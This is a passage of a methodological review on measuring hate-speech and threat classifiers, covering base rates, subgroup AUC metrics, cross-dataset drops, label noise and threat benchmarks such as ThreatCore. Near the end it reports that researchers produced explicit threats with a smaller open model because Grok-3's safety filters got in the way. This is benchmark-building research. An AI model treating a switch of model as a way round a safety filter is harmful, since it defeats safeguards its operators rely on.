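F1 depends on how much hate the test set contains. Let R be recall, f the false-alarm rate (the share of harmless posts that the classifier flags) and π the share of posts that are hateful. Then

F1 = 2πR / [π(1 + R) + (1 − π)f]

The table applies this to a classifier with a recall of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05, run on three sets of 10,000 posts.

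| Share hateful | Hateful posts caught | Hateful posts missed | False alarms | Precision | F1 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,000 | 1,000 | 250 | 94% | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| 10% | 800 | 200 | 450 | 64% | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| 1% | 80 | 20 | 495 | 14% | 0.24 | 0.61 |

The classifier misses one in five hateful posts in every test set. F1 falls from one set to the next because there are fewer hateful posts to catch and more harmless ones to wrongly flag.

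This affects the cross-platform table too, since 11.4% of the Stormfront posts are hateful but only 5.3% of the Twitter posts are. A model with a recall of 0.62 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05 on both platforms would score about 78 on Stormfront and 73 on Twitter. So roughly five points of the 20-point drop could come just from the difference in how many posts are hateful.

A study that claims a classifier misses more hate on new data needs to report recall on both test sets, at a stated threshold. It should also report the false-alarm rate, because a classifier that flags everything has perfect recall.

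### Scores for one group at a time

AUC, short for "area under the curve", does not depend on the threshold or on the share of hateful comments in the test set. It is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and random scores give 0.5.

Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, adapted AUC to individual groups. They split the test comments into those that mention the group (the subgroup) and all the others (the background), then compared three pairs:

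- Subgroup AUC compares toxic and harmless comments within the subgroup. A low value means the model can't tell them apart.
- BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) compares toxic background comments with harmless subgroup comments. A low value points to false alarms about the group.
- BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) compares harmless background comments with toxic subgroup comments. A low value points to misses.

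Suppose the background has two toxic comments, scored 0.80 and 0.60, and two harmless ones, scored 0.10 and 0.30. Suppose also that the model tends to score comments about group A too high and comments about group B too low.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of toxic comments | 0.95, 0.85 | 0.50, 0.20 |
| Scores of harmless comments | 0.70, 0.40 | 0.15, 0.05 |
| Subgroup AUC | 1.00 | 1.00 |
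| BPSN AUC | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| BNSP AUC | 1.00 | 0.75 |

BNSP for group B compares toxic comments scored 0.50 and 0.20 with harmless ones scored 0.10 and 0.30. Three of the four pairs are in the right order, but the toxic comment at 0.20 ranks below the harmless one at 0.30.

A classifier can have a perfect BNSP and still miss toxic comments about a group. If group B's toxic comments had scored 0.50 and 0.40, all three measures would be perfect, but a site with a threshold of 0.55 would catch both toxic background comments and miss both toxic comments about group B. Another measure from Borkan and colleagues, the positive average equality gap, does reflect this difference. It is one half minus the probability that a toxic background comment outscores a toxic subgroup comment. Zero is ideal, and here the gap would be −0.5, the lowest possible value. Because the gap averages over all thresholds,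 a site that wants to know what it misses still has to measure each group's recall at the threshold it uses.

In *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, Surana (2026) trained DistilBERT on 160,000 comments from CivilComments and got an overall AUC of 0.940. BPSN was much lower for several groups, at 0.76 for Black people, 0.78 for white people, 0.80 for gay people and 0.82 for Muslims. This is the familiar pattern of false alarms on identity terms.

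BNSP was high, between 0.95 and 0.96, for white people, Christians, women and men. Surana gives no value for Black people, Muslims, gay people or Jews, because the 20,000 test comments included fewer than 50 toxic ones about each. BNSP is the measure that would reveal missed toxic comments, so the high values for the first four groups don't show that the classifier catches such comments about the other four.

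Another common measure is worst-group accuracy on CivilComments-WILDS, a version of the same comments from a collection of benchmarks on changing data. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) defines it as the lowest accuracy among 16 overlapping groups, each combining one of eight identities with one of the two labels, such as "toxic and mentions women". The score is the model's recall for the worst group if that group is toxic, or one minus its false-alarm rate for the group if it is harmless.

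In *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026), the lowest accuracy was 44.0%, on harmless comments that mention Black people. The model wrongly flagged the other 56% of these comments, so the figure doesn't measure misses. Ravuru and Srivastava report 70.1% for a method that reduces reliance on shortcuts by retraining only a model's last layer on balanced groups of comments. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) notes that most methods have difficulty getting beyond the low 70s. It also reports results for a version with four groups instead of 16, and results from the two versions are not comparable.

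If the group with the lowest accuracy is a harmless one, a developer can raise worst-group accuracy by making the model flag less, which may increase misses. Papers should report which group was worst before and after the change, and give recall for the toxic groups.

### Cross-dataset results since 2019

In 2019 Arango, Pérez and Poblete examined systems with nearly perfect scores on English hate speech datasets. They found that such scores often went with flawed testing methods, according to *Cross-lingual Hate Speech Detection using Transformer Models* (2021). Also in 2019, Swamy, Jamatia and Gambäck tested models across four English datasets, and macro-F1 fell by 2 to 30 points.

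In 2021 Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner extended this to nine datasets and four kinds of classifier. Models trained on broad labels such as "toxic", "abusive" or "offensive" transferred better than models trained on "hate speech", probably because particular words often mark offensive language, and a swear word is as good a clue on one site as on another. Good transfer can therefore be a sign that a model relies on words that are common everywhere.

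Large drops persist in recent work. In *Aligning Implied Statements for Implicit Hate Speech Generalizability*, Muhamad and Sari (2026) trained BERT on the *Latent Hatred* tweets. Its macro-F1 was 77.7 on the *Latent Hatred* test set and 56.9 on SBIC, a set of Reddit posts labelled for social bias. The SBIC score is 20.8 points below the *Latent Hatred* score and 26.8 points below the 83.7 that a model trained on SBIC achieves on the same posts. On DynaHate, whose makers worked with a model in the loop to produce challenging examples, the BERT model scored 53.3. DynaHate is 46% hateful, so random guessing would score about 50.

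Larger models do better but still lose a lot. In *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets*, an instruction-tuned LLM reached a macro-F1 of 64 when the test set changed from *Latent Hatred* to SBIC. The same paper shows that a home score is a poor guide to transfer. Training only a final layer on top of a language model, instead of adjusting the whole model, lowered the score by less than 2 points on the home test but by up to 7 on other datasets. *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026) also reports limited progress toward models that perform well on unseen kinds of data, although its own instruction-tuned model often matched or beat single-task models.

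Some papers test a model on outside datasets without reporting its score on data from the same source as its training set. *PersonaHate* (2026) reports that a model trained on synthetic posts has an F1 of 70.9 on HateXplain and 89.8 on HateBenchSet, and calls this relatively stable. But the same model produced both scores, so the 19-point difference must come from the test sets, which differ in their posts, their labels and possibly their share of hate.

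Recent results are most useful for studying misses when they report recall. In *Towards Generalizable Generic Harmful Speech Datasets for Implicit Hate Speech Detection*, Almohaimeed et al. (2025) trained BERT on four general datasets and tested it on *Latent Hatred*. They averaged the results of five tests, each using 500 posts labelled as implicit hate and 500 others.

| Trained on | Recall on implicit hate | Reported F1 | Implied false-alarm rate |
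|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | 0.06 | 0.51 | 4% |
| Davidson | 0.60 | 0.56 | 47% |
| Founta | 0.46 | 0.59 | 29% |
| HateXplain | 0.70 | 0.62 | 46% |

A recall of 0.06 limits F1 for the hateful class to at most 0.12. The reported F1 therefore seems to pool both classes, which makes it equal to accuracy. When half the sample is hateful, accuracy is the average of recall and the share of non-hateful posts that the classifier passes, which gives the last column.

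The first two models differ by only 0.05 in F1, yet one catches ten times as much implicit hate as the other. The false-alarm rates are also misleading, because this test counts openly hateful posts as negatives, so correctly flagging them as hateful lowers a model's score. Almohaimeed and colleagues rely on recall here for that reason.

The Waseem and Hovy model caught only 6%, although 72% of the abusive posts in its training data contain no term on the researchers' list of offensive words. This fits the earlier evidence that such models learned about football and a few prolific authors. But the two datasets also cover different targets, so the 6% figure doesn't prove this.

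### One day on Twitter

Most of these test sets contain far more hate than a real platform does. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) is a realistic test set of tweets posted on 21 September 2022, with 20,000 drawn at random for each of eight languages and each of four English-speaking countries (India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States). Three people labelled every tweet. On average, 0.7% were hateful.

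One study measured the average precision (the area under the precision-recall curve) of Perspective API, publicly available classifiers and two small LLMs from 2024. It averaged 87.2% on HateCheck, 40% on existing academic datasets and 9.4% on tweets from a single day.

These figures are less comparable than they look, because average precision depends on the share of posts that are hateful. A model that scored posts at random would get about 69% on the English HateCheck and 0.7% on *HateDay*, which are the shares of hateful posts in each. So 87.2% on HateCheck is only modestly better than chance, while 9.4% on *HateDay* is about 13 times chance. The 9.4% is still a real problem, because most of the posts the models flag on Twitter would be harmless. But we can't conclude from it that the models miss a larger share of hate there than in academic datasets.

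Tonneau and colleagues also calculated how much of the hate moderators would find if they reviewed only the highest-scoring tweets, which is recall at a stated threshold. By reviewing the top 1%, they would find between 20% and 40% of the hate for most languages and countries. With a perfect ranking, nearly all of it would be in that 1%, except in India, where 1.7% of tweets were hateful. By reviewing the top 10%, they would find between 70% and 90% in most cases but only 40% in Turkish. For English alone, they would have to review 5.1 million tweets a day to cover that 10%.

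Among the hateful tweets outside the top 1%, political hate was over-represented in ten of the 12 samples and hate about gender in seven. Hate about religion was under-represented in ten and hate about race in eight. Models also did better where the targets in academic datasets matched those in the day's tweets (a correlation of 0.76), while the amount of labelled data had no significant effect. One would expect this if classifiers learn the vocabulary of the groups attacked in their training data.

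Different definitions of hate could also explain the political finding. *HateDay* counts "Greens are vermin" as hate, but other datasets don't protect political groups. For example, Ramponi and Tonelli counted attacks on these groups as non-hateful when they prepared the Gab posts. A model trained under that rule would label the tweet non-hateful, which is correct by the labels it learned from. Human labellers were also more likely to have disagreed about the tweets that were missed.

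The fall in average precision varied widely. Perspective API's score fell from 58.9% on academic data to 10.1% on the day's tweets for English, but only from 40.1% to 37.7% for French. Some of this variation may be due to chance, since the number of hateful tweets in each sample ranged from 31 (Kenya) to 430 (India). The study predates current LLMs, and nobody seems to have repeated it with them.

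### Other reasons for a drop

A model can score lower on a new test set because it relies on particular words. Its score can also drop because the new labels follow a different definition of hate, the share of hateful posts is different, the posts cover new topics or targets, or the labels contain more mistakes. Most cross-dataset studies change several of these at once.

The AUC of Surana's model fell from 0.940 on its original test set to 0.564 on HateXplain, barely better than random scores. The share of hate speech in each test set can't explain the drop, because AUC doesn't depend on it. But the definition of a positive changed. The model had learned to detect toxicity, and on HateXplain Surana counted only hate speech as positive. Posts that were merely offensive counted as negatives, so giving an insult a high score, which was correct in the original test, became an error. HateXplain's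 social media posts also differ from the news comments on which the model was trained. The experiment doesn't show how much each change contributed to the drop.

Labels depend on who supplies them, even under one definition. In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022) had three groups of American raters, who identified as African American, LGBTQ or neither, label the same comments. Many of the comments mentioned Black or LGBTQ people, and rater identity had a statistically significant effect on the toxicity labels for those that did. The same model could therefore score differently on the same text if different people labelled it.

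Plain labelling mistakes distort measured recall most when hate is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 posts are hateful and a model catches 80 of them. If labellers wrongly mark 1% of the 9,900 harmless posts as hateful, the test set has 199 posts labelled hateful. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the model flags about five of the 99 mislabelled posts, so its measured recall is 85 out of 199, or 43%, although its true recall is 80%.

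Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection*, tried to separate the drop in score caused by a new dataset from the drop caused by a new language. They trained a multilingual version of BERT on OLID, an English dataset, and tested it on MLMA, which has posts in English, French and Arabic. Macro-F1 was 0.795 on OLID and 0.431 on the English part of MLMA. They called this difference of 0.364 the dataset effect, since the language was the same. Scores on the French and Arabic parts were 0.065 and 0.177 lower than on the English part, which they called the language effect. They concluded that the loss came mainly from different labelling standards.

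The subtraction is a good idea, but the dataset effect includes every difference between the two datasets. One large difference is the share of offensive posts, which is about a third in OLID's training data and 88% in the English part of MLMA. The paper reports the model's recall on OLID as 68%. If OLID's test set has about the same mix as its training data, the model's false-alarm rate there was about 10%. With the same recall and false-alarm rate, a model would score about 0.61 on the English MLMA posts. The different mix of posts alone could explain half of the dataset effect.

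The other half probably includes more misses. If the false-alarm rate stayed at 10%, recall would have to fall to about 41% to produce the observed 0.431. The estimated language effect, however, may be too low. An unchanged model would score about 0.72 on the Arabic posts because their mix is more even, so subtracting the English loss removes too much.

The effect of relying on particular words is hard to separate from the effect of a new topic, because that reliance is often why a classifier does worse on the new topic. A classifier that relied on "football" to find sexism would do much worse when the subject changed to cooking.

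### Isolating the effect of words

*Compositional Generalisation for Explainable Hate Speech Detection* points out that most tests of generalisation don't measure how the new data differ from the old. To find out how much of a drop comes from words, an experimenter could remove the other causes one at a time:

1. Have the same people relabel a sample from both test sets under one written definition, with several labels per post. This removes differences in definition and much of the noise.
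2. Keep one threshold and report recall and the false-alarm rate for each set, so that the share of hate no longer matters.
3. Compare hateful posts about the same target group in both sets.
4. Within each set, divide those posts into ones that contain a chosen cue, such as a slur, and ones that don't. Calculate recall for each part.
5. Take hateful posts that contain the cue, rewrite them without it while keeping the hateful meaning, and count how many fall below the threshold.

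Step 4 shows where the loss is. The invented recalls below are three possible results.

| | Home, with cue | Home, without cue | New set, with cue | New set, without cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the vocabulary changed | 95% | 40% | 95% | 40% |
| Something else changed too | 95% | 40% | 70% | 15% |
| The cue makes no difference | 80% | 80% | 55% | 55% |

In the top row, overall recall falls only if fewer hateful posts in the new set contain the cue, as in the earlier formula for the mix of posts. In the middle row, recall also falls by 25 points in both parts, so the experimenter should look for harder posts or other cues. In the bottom row, this cue can't explain the loss.

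Step 5 rewrites posts to check that the cue itself causes the gap. Ravuru and Srivastava's system makes similar edits but measures the average fall in score, whereas misses depend on how many hateful posts fall below the threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, a fall from 0.55 to 0.45 creates a miss, but a larger fall from 0.99 to 0.70 does not. The rewritten posts also need new labels, because the edit may have removed the hate.

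None of the cross-dataset studies described here carried out all five steps. The drops they report are good evidence that classifiers perform worse on new data, but weaker evidence that word shortcuts are the reason.

### Duplicates, seeds and small samples

Errors in the test itself can create or hide a drop. One such error is leaving copies of the same post in both the training and the test data. This happens easily with retweets, or when a researcher copies rare hateful posts to balance a dataset before splitting it. If a model's true recall is 70%, but a tenth of the hateful test posts are copies it has memorised, its measured recall on the home test set is 73%. A test set from another source has no such copies, so the drop looks 3 points larger than it is. Ramponi and Tonelli removed duplicates before training for this reason. Having different posts by the same author in both sets can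 have a similar effect, which a researcher can avoid by keeping all of an author's posts in one set.

Training also involves chance. A random seed determines, among other things, the order of the training examples, so two runs on the same data can give different classifiers. Ren and colleagues trained their OLID model further on 500 English posts from MLMA and tested it on OLID again. They did this three times, with a new seed and a new sample of posts each time, and got macro-F1 scores of 0.371, 0.686 and 0.248. The average is 0.435, but a 95% confidence interval based on these three scores would cover almost the entire scale.

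Ramponi and Tonelli's results varied much less between runs. The Stormfront model's standard deviation was 0.9 points on the Stormfront test set and 0.8 on Twitter, so chance in training can't explain a drop of 20 points. But it could explain the Twitter model's one-point loss on Stormfront, which is hardly larger than the variation between runs.

A small test set leaves a score uncertain, even if the training is repeated. A tenth of the Stormfront data is about 1,045 posts, of which about 119 are hateful. If a model catches 70% of the hateful posts, the 95% interval for its recall runs from about 62% to 78%. The bootstrap is a common way to calculate such an interval for any score. The researcher draws posts at random from the test set, allowing repeats, until the sample is as large as the original, and then calculates the score. The researcher repeats this many times (Surana used 1,000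 rounds), and the middle 95% of the scores form the interval.

To compare two models on one test set, the researcher should use the same resampled posts for both, because a post that is hard for one model is often hard for the other. To compare one model on two test sets, the researcher should resample each set separately, and the difference will be more uncertain than either score. With about 120 hateful posts in each set and a recall near 70%, a 10-point drop could be due to chance.

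Narrowing the interval for a single recall to 3 points either way would require about 900 hateful posts. At the 0.7% rate of hateful tweets found in *HateDay*, a team would have to label about 128,000 random tweets to find that many.

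## Why threats of violence are missed

Threats are even rarer than hate, so good test data is even harder to collect. For *Cross-Platform Violence Detection on Social Media*, Chen, Beland and colleagues (2025) had three people label each of 30,000 posts from Reddit, Parler (a social network popular with the American right) and a forum for incels (men who struggle to find partners, and whose forums are full of hatred of women). At least two of the three people called only 243 of the posts violent, which in practice mostly meant that the post was a threat.

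Threats made up 1.56% of posts on Parler, 0.73% on an incel forum and 0.12% on Reddit, which bans them. At Reddit's rate, a team would have to read about 750,000 random posts to find 900 threats, roughly the number needed to estimate recall to within three percentage points.

Violent words are a poor guide to threats. "I'll kill you if you tell me how it ends" is a joke between friends, while telling a parent that their daughter walks home alone on Tuesdays is a threat, though it contains no violent words. A classifier that had learned a list of violent verbs would flag the joke and miss the threat.

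### Violent words in harmless posts

Alshehri, Nagoudi and Abdul-Mageed (2020) show how often violent words are harmless in *Understanding and Detecting Dangerous Speech in Social Media*. They listed 286 Arabic phrases in which the writer threatens the reader directly, such as "I slaughter you" and "I stab you", and in two weeks collected 2.8 million tweets containing at least one of them. They labelled 5,011 of these tweets and found that only 1,375, or 27%, were threats. Many of the others were metaphors, such as football fans "slaughtering" a rival team or people in love "burning" with longing.

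The two annotators often disagreed at first. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.57 on the first 1,000 tweets and reached 0.90 only after they had discussed the hard cases and written rules for them. Threats with a friendly emoji and anything about sport counted as safe, while "I slaughter you" without context counted as dangerous.

Rules like these make labels more consistent, but they can also tie particular words to a label. "Hahaha" appeared in 9.9% of the safe tweets and 1.1% of the dangerous ones, so a model trained on them may learn to treat laughter as a sign of safety. It might then miss a death threat that a stalker ends with a laugh.

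Alshehri and colleagues deleted the 286 phrases before training their own models, so the models had to classify each tweet by its other words. The best model reached a macro-F1 of 0.60, compared with 0.37 for labeling every tweet "safe". Its published accuracy of 78% is inconsistent with that F1, so the score may be wrong. The other words evidently help, but not enough to distinguish threats from banter reliably.

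News causes the same problem on a larger scale. In *Posts of Peril* (Burghardt, Fessler and colleagues, 2026), students labelled random posts about the Israel-Hamas war, and 74% of the usable ones described a hazard, meaning something that could harm the writer or other people. The figure was 10% for posts about the 2022 French election. A report of an air strike describes a hazard but threatens nobody, so a classifier that confused hazards with threats would flag most posts about a war. Political commentary also uses violent metaphors, such as one candidate "destroying" another in a debate, and *A neural network to classify metaphorical violence on cable news* (2018) describes a model built specifically to recognise them.

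People who assess threats professionally consider more than violent words. *The Grievance Dictionary* (2020) surveyed experienced assessors, who listed signs of planning, the writer's relationship to the target, desperation, jealous delusions, politeness, the number of earlier messages and the font. Lacking such context probably reduces a classifier's accuracy most when the writer and the target know each other, because the writer can rely on shared knowledge and leave the violence unsaid.

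### What counts as a threat

Datasets define threats differently, so a prediction that is correct under one definition can be wrong under another. The best-known collection of YouTube comments counts support for violence as well as threats, and its labellers also marked violent passages copied from the Bible or the Quran. *Aggression-annotated Corpus of Hindi-English Code-mixed Data* (2018) includes suicidal intentions under "physical threat". *Close to Human-Level Agreement* (2024), which used GPT-4 to label incel posts, puts self-directed violence in a separate category.

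Chen and colleagues do not count a call for violence as a threat if only a state could carry it out, unless the poster has the power to order it. Under their rule, an ordinary user who says the United States should invade Canada and kill everyone has not made a threat. The YouTube collection labels a comment calling for a nuclear strike on Mecca as a threat, although their rule would probably exclude it.

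Chen's labellers used one definition and trained as a group, but they still disagreed on 676 posts, nearly three times the number finally labelled violent. They disagreed about hypotheticals ("If X happens, then people should..."), satire, and whether harm was likely. Many of the posts that a classifier misses are presumably similar to the ones they disagreed on.

In *ThreatCore*, Bruni, Bardazzi and Tesconi (2026) tried to put older datasets under one definition. They define a threat as a statement intended to announce harm, injury or punishment to a target, mainly to intimidate or coerce. They separate explicit threats from implicit ones, which by their rule contain no direct violent vocabulary. They label everything else a non-threat, however vulgar or hateful.

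Two annotators independently relabelled every text that the older datasets had marked as some kind of threat. The table shows how many were still labelled as threats.

| Dataset and original label | Texts | Explicit threat | Implicit threat | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw comments: threat | 1,457 | 1,076 | 56 | 22% |
| *Latent Hatred*: threatening | 666 | 149 | 64 | 68% |
| DynaHate: threatening | 606 | 476 | 47 | 14% |
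| Gab Hate Corpus: threat | 918 | 329 | 88 | 54% |
| ETHOS: violence | 142 | 108 | 11 | 16% |
| BREE-HD: sexist threat | 900 | 818 | 72 | 1% |
| BREE-HD: non-sexist threat | 1,193 | 83 | 10 | 92% |
| ThreatGram101: judicial threat | 4,658 | 90 | 58 | 97% |
| ThreatGram101: non-judicial threat | 5,393 | 3,206 | 403 | 33% |

In the combined set of 15,691 texts, 56% were not threats under the new definition. Bruni and colleagues take this as evidence of label noise, and for some datasets it probably is, since most of BREE-HD's "non-sexist threats" turned out to be plain insults. But about half of the texts that didn't meet the definition are ThreatGram101's "judicial threats", which are Telegram replies such as "Lock her up!" That dataset already labeled calls for legal punishment separately from other threats, so their inclusion reflects a broader definition rather than mistakes. Without the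 judicial threats, the share of texts that don't meet the new definition drops to about 38%.

The *Latent Hatred* row is surprising because that corpus was built to contain implicit hate. Of its 666 "threatening" tweets, only 213 were threats under the new definition, and more than two thirds of those were explicit. So few of the labelled tweets were veiled threats that the label is a poor measure of how well a model finds them.

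The new labels don't follow the new definition exactly either. "Lock her up!" calls for punishment but is labeled a non-threat. "He needs to be tortured" is labeled an explicit threat, although it doesn't announce anything to the man or try to make him do anything. In practice the annotators seem to have looked for physical harm. They agreed very well (0.91 after correcting for chance), but they may have been agreeing on a rule that differs from the written one.

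### Pairs of words from eight videos

Early threat detectors looked for specific words. In *Automatic Detection of Hateful Comments in Online Discussion* (2017), which expands a 2014 paper, Hammer reasoned that a threat usually combines someone who will act, a violent word and a victim. He used 24,840 sentences from comments on eight YouTube videos about subjects such as immigration, halal slaughter and Anders Behring Breivik, the Norwegian far-right mass murderer. In 1,469 of the sentences, the writer threatened violence or sympathised with it.

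The method works as follows:

1. Find the words that are significantly correlated with the threat label in the training data. There were about 300.
2. Record every pair of these words that occurs in a sentence.
3. Give each pair the weight 1/(d + 1), where d is the number of words between its members, and add the weights if the pair occurs more than once.
4. Train a simple classifier on the pairs and the single words together.

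In "I will kill Muslims and I will kill Jews", the pair "I" and "kill" occurs twice with one word in between, so it gets 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. In "We love to kill Muslims", two words separate "we" from "kill", so the pair gets 1/3. Distant pairs get less weight on the assumption that a "kill" farther from "I" or "we" is less likely to be something the writer intends to do.

With the threshold set to flag 5% of harmless sentences, the classifier missed 9.7% of the threats. It missed 13.9% when it used only single words, and 16.1% when it used pairs made from 300 randomly chosen common words, so the choice of words mattered. Because threats were rare, 43% of the sentences flagged by even the best version were harmless.

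The strongest predictors included "kill", "burn" and the pair "I" and "kill", as one would hope, but also "breivik", "deport" and "deported". These are topic words, like "football" in the sexism data. They were useful because the videos were about a mass murderer and immigration, but would do little to detect a threat against a referee or a former wife.

Wester, Øvrelid and colleagues (2016), in *Threat detection in online discussions*, asked whether information about grammar and meaning would help detect threats. They used a slightly larger version of the same collection, with 28,643 sentences, 1,384 of them threats. Their simplest features were words, dictionary forms of words, and runs of two or three words. They also used parts of speech, grammatical relations (for instance, that "them" is the object of "kill") and groups of words with related meanings.

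None of the additions beat the plain word features. The best system reached an F1 of 0.69 on held-out sentences, with a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.64. It therefore found about 179 of the 281 threats and missed 102.

Wester's system missed 36% of threats and Hammer's missed 10%, but much of that difference could come from their different thresholds. Wester and colleagues tuned their system for F1, and its precision implies that it flagged only about 1% of harmless sentences, compared with 5% for Hammer's.

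This result does not show that detecting threats is mainly a matter of words. Knowing that "kill" and "slaughter" are related only helps when a test sentence uses a word that was rare in training. If the test sentences come from arguments under the same few videos, they tend to repeat familiar words, so a feature that would help elsewhere is unlikely to improve the results. Both papers also acknowledge that automatic grammar tools make many errors on misspelled comments, so the grammatical features may have been inaccurate.

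Hammer divided the sentences at random, so sentences from the same quarrel, or even the same comment, could appear in both the training and the test data. Training on seven videos and testing on the eighth would have been harder and more informative. Hammer, Riegler and colleagues (2019) released the collection publicly as *THREAT*. Chen and colleagues report that the public version has 19 videos, which is still a narrow base for a general threat detector.

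### From YouTube to three other platforms

Chen and colleagues tested how well threat detection transfers by combining the YouTube collection with posts they gathered from other platforms. They trained a naive Bayes classifier, which treats a text as an unordered bag of words and adds up how strongly each word goes with the label. Because threats were rare, they kept all of them and drew an equal number of harmless texts at random, so guessing would get 50% right. That left 2,774 texts from YouTube and only 484 from the other platforms.

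| Trained on | Accuracy on YouTube | Accuracy on Reddit, Parler and incel posts |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 82.2% | 68.0% |
| Reddit, Parler and incel posts | 72.3% | 73.6% |

The model trained on YouTube scored 14.2 points lower on the other three platforms than on YouTube. Those posts are harder, since even the model trained on them scored only 73.6%, which is 5.6 points above the YouTube model. The model trained on the other platforms scored just 1.3 points lower on YouTube, but that was 9.9 points below the YouTube model. The scores on the other three platforms come from only 484 posts, so each is uncertain by about four points either way, and the 5.6-point gap is not firmly established.

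Accuracy doesn't show whether the YouTube model missed more threats, and neither do the published precision, recall and F1, which are averages over violent and harmless posts. On a balanced sample, a model can only score an accuracy of 0.680, an average precision of 0.720 and an average F1 of 0.665 if it gets about 89% of one class right and 47% of the other. The averages are the same whichever class had the lower figure, so the model either missed more than half of the threats or caught most of them and flagged more than half of the harmless posts.

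Chen and colleagues read some of the errors and found that, across platforms, the models often missed euphemisms and coded language, references that only members of a particular culture would understand, and allusions to historical violence such as the guillotine. The models also missed threats in long, otherwise peaceful posts. The YouTube labels apply to single sentences and the new labels to whole posts, so a model trained on YouTube had no training examples of a threat surrounded by paragraphs of other text.

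Chen and colleagues are more hopeful. They write that the linguistic markers of violence are "sufficiently universal to enable effective cross-platform detection", and suggest that a small platform could start from existing data and add a little of its own. Their results offer some support for this. The models transferred better than chance despite different sites and labelling rules, and a model trained on both collections reached 81.0%, although most of the test sentences came from YouTube.

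But a small platform wouldn't have a balanced sample. Suppose 81 of 10,000 posts are threats, the rate in Chen's data. If the YouTube model was worse at recognizing threats than harmless posts, it would catch about 38 of the threats and flag more than 1,000 harmless posts. If it was worse at recognizing harmless posts, it would catch about 72 threats and flag more than 5,000 harmless posts. In either case, the model wouldn't be much use without a large team of moderators. The shared markers may also be little more than "kill", "shoot" and "hang", in which case the model would transfer well on explicit threats but detect veiled ones poorly.

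### How many threats current tools catch

ThreatCore labels explicit and implicit threats separately. Relabelling had produced only about 800 implicit threats, so Bruni and colleagues used language models to write more. They generated implicit threats with Grok-3 and explicit ones with a small open model, Qwen 2.5, because Grok-3's safety filters interfered with explicit threats. Some of the implicit threats allude to real crimes, accidents or disasters that happened after the models' training data ended, to stop a model from relying on memorised cases. The same two annotators labelled every generated text. The benchmark has 21,764 texts, of which about 7,550 are explicit threats, 4,920 are implicit threats and 9,300 are non-threats.

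With a threshold of 0.7 on its threat score, Perspective API had a recall of 0.221 on explicit threats and 0.005 on implicit ones. It missed about 5,900 explicit threats and caught only about 25 of the 4,920 implicit ones.

The threshold accounts for some of the missed threats. Perspective flagged only 0.7% of the non-threats, so a site could have lowered the threshold considerably before false alarms became a burden, though the published results don't show how many more threats this would have caught. Anyone who used the conventional cut-off of 0.7 to count threats in a collection of posts would have found very few of them, and almost none of the veiled ones.

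Bruni and colleagues also tested six language models with written instructions, and a version of ModernBERT, a smaller model that can sort texts into named classes without further training. Several caught far more implicit threats than Perspective, but mostly because they labelled far more texts as threats. In the table, the second and third columns give the shares of implicit threats and of non-threats that each system labelled correctly. The last column, calculated from the published precision and recall, gives the share of all threats, explicit or implicit, that the system labelled as non-threats.

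| System | Recall on implicit threats | Non-threats correctly passed | Threats passed as non-threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | 90% | 9% | 2% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 89% | 32% | 2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 84% | 56% | 5% |
| GPT-oss (20B) | 78% | 66% | 8% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 74% | 48% | 11% |
| Grok-3 | 61% | 83% | 24% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 46% | 86% | unclear |
| Perspective API | 0.5% | 99% | 86% |

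Except for Qwen, models lower in the table have lower recall on implicit threats but pass more of the non-threats. ModernBERT had the highest recall, but it also flagged 91% of the non-threats, so its flags barely help to tell threats from non-threats. Llama flagged about two thirds of the non-threats. Qwen missed more threats than GPT-oss and raised more false alarms.

Recall on implicit threats makes most of these systems appear to miss more threats than they do. The models had to label each post as an explicit threat, an implicit threat or harmless. Labelling an implicit threat as explicit counted as an error, although a moderator would still have seen the post. GPT-oss failed to label 22% of implicit threats as implicit, but it labelled only 8% of all threats harmless. Grok-3 labelled 24% of all threats harmless but raised far fewer false alarms.

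The false alarms would also be less common on a real site. Most of the benchmark's non-threats are texts that someone had once labelled as a threat, so it contains many furious political comments and few everyday posts. Typical false alarms were "lock her up!!" and "All the FBI should be put in prison", which suggests that the models often classified anger as intent. The models also missed an explicit call for non-binary people to be shot, apparently because its author had stretched out the letters of "need" and "shot".

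### Asking who will do what to whom

Bruni and colleagues then tried giving the classifiers some of the structure that Hammer had looked for in word pairs. They had a language model name the actor, the harmful action and the victim in each text, and passed these to the classifier along with the text. In "We know where your shop is, and wood burns fast", the actor is the writer, the implied action is arson and the victim is the shopkeeper. Naming the arson makes the threat more explicit.

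Results varied by model. Qwen improved most clearly, passing more non-threats (58%, up from 48%) and missing fewer threats (about 7%, down from 11%). Llama's false alarms dropped by almost half, but it missed 9% of threats, up from 2%. GPT-oss missed about 14% of threats, nearly twice as many as before.

Phi-4 had the largest reported gain, with recall on implicit threats rising from 0.46 to 0.91. Its original scores are hard to interpret because their precision and recall imply about 23,000 predictions on a benchmark of 21,764 texts, while the other models' scores match the benchmark's size almost exactly. Phi-4's scores would come closer to fitting the 15,691 texts that remain without the generated examples. If Phi-4 was first tested on those texts and then on the full benchmark, the comparison is unfair. Uneven results over its five runs could also explain the mismatch.

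The experiment couldn't include GPT-4o-mini or Grok-3. The researchers accessed both through Microsoft's Azure service, whose safety filters blocked the models from writing out the violent action. A company that uses a hosted language model to find threats may run into the same problem.

### Limits of the benchmark

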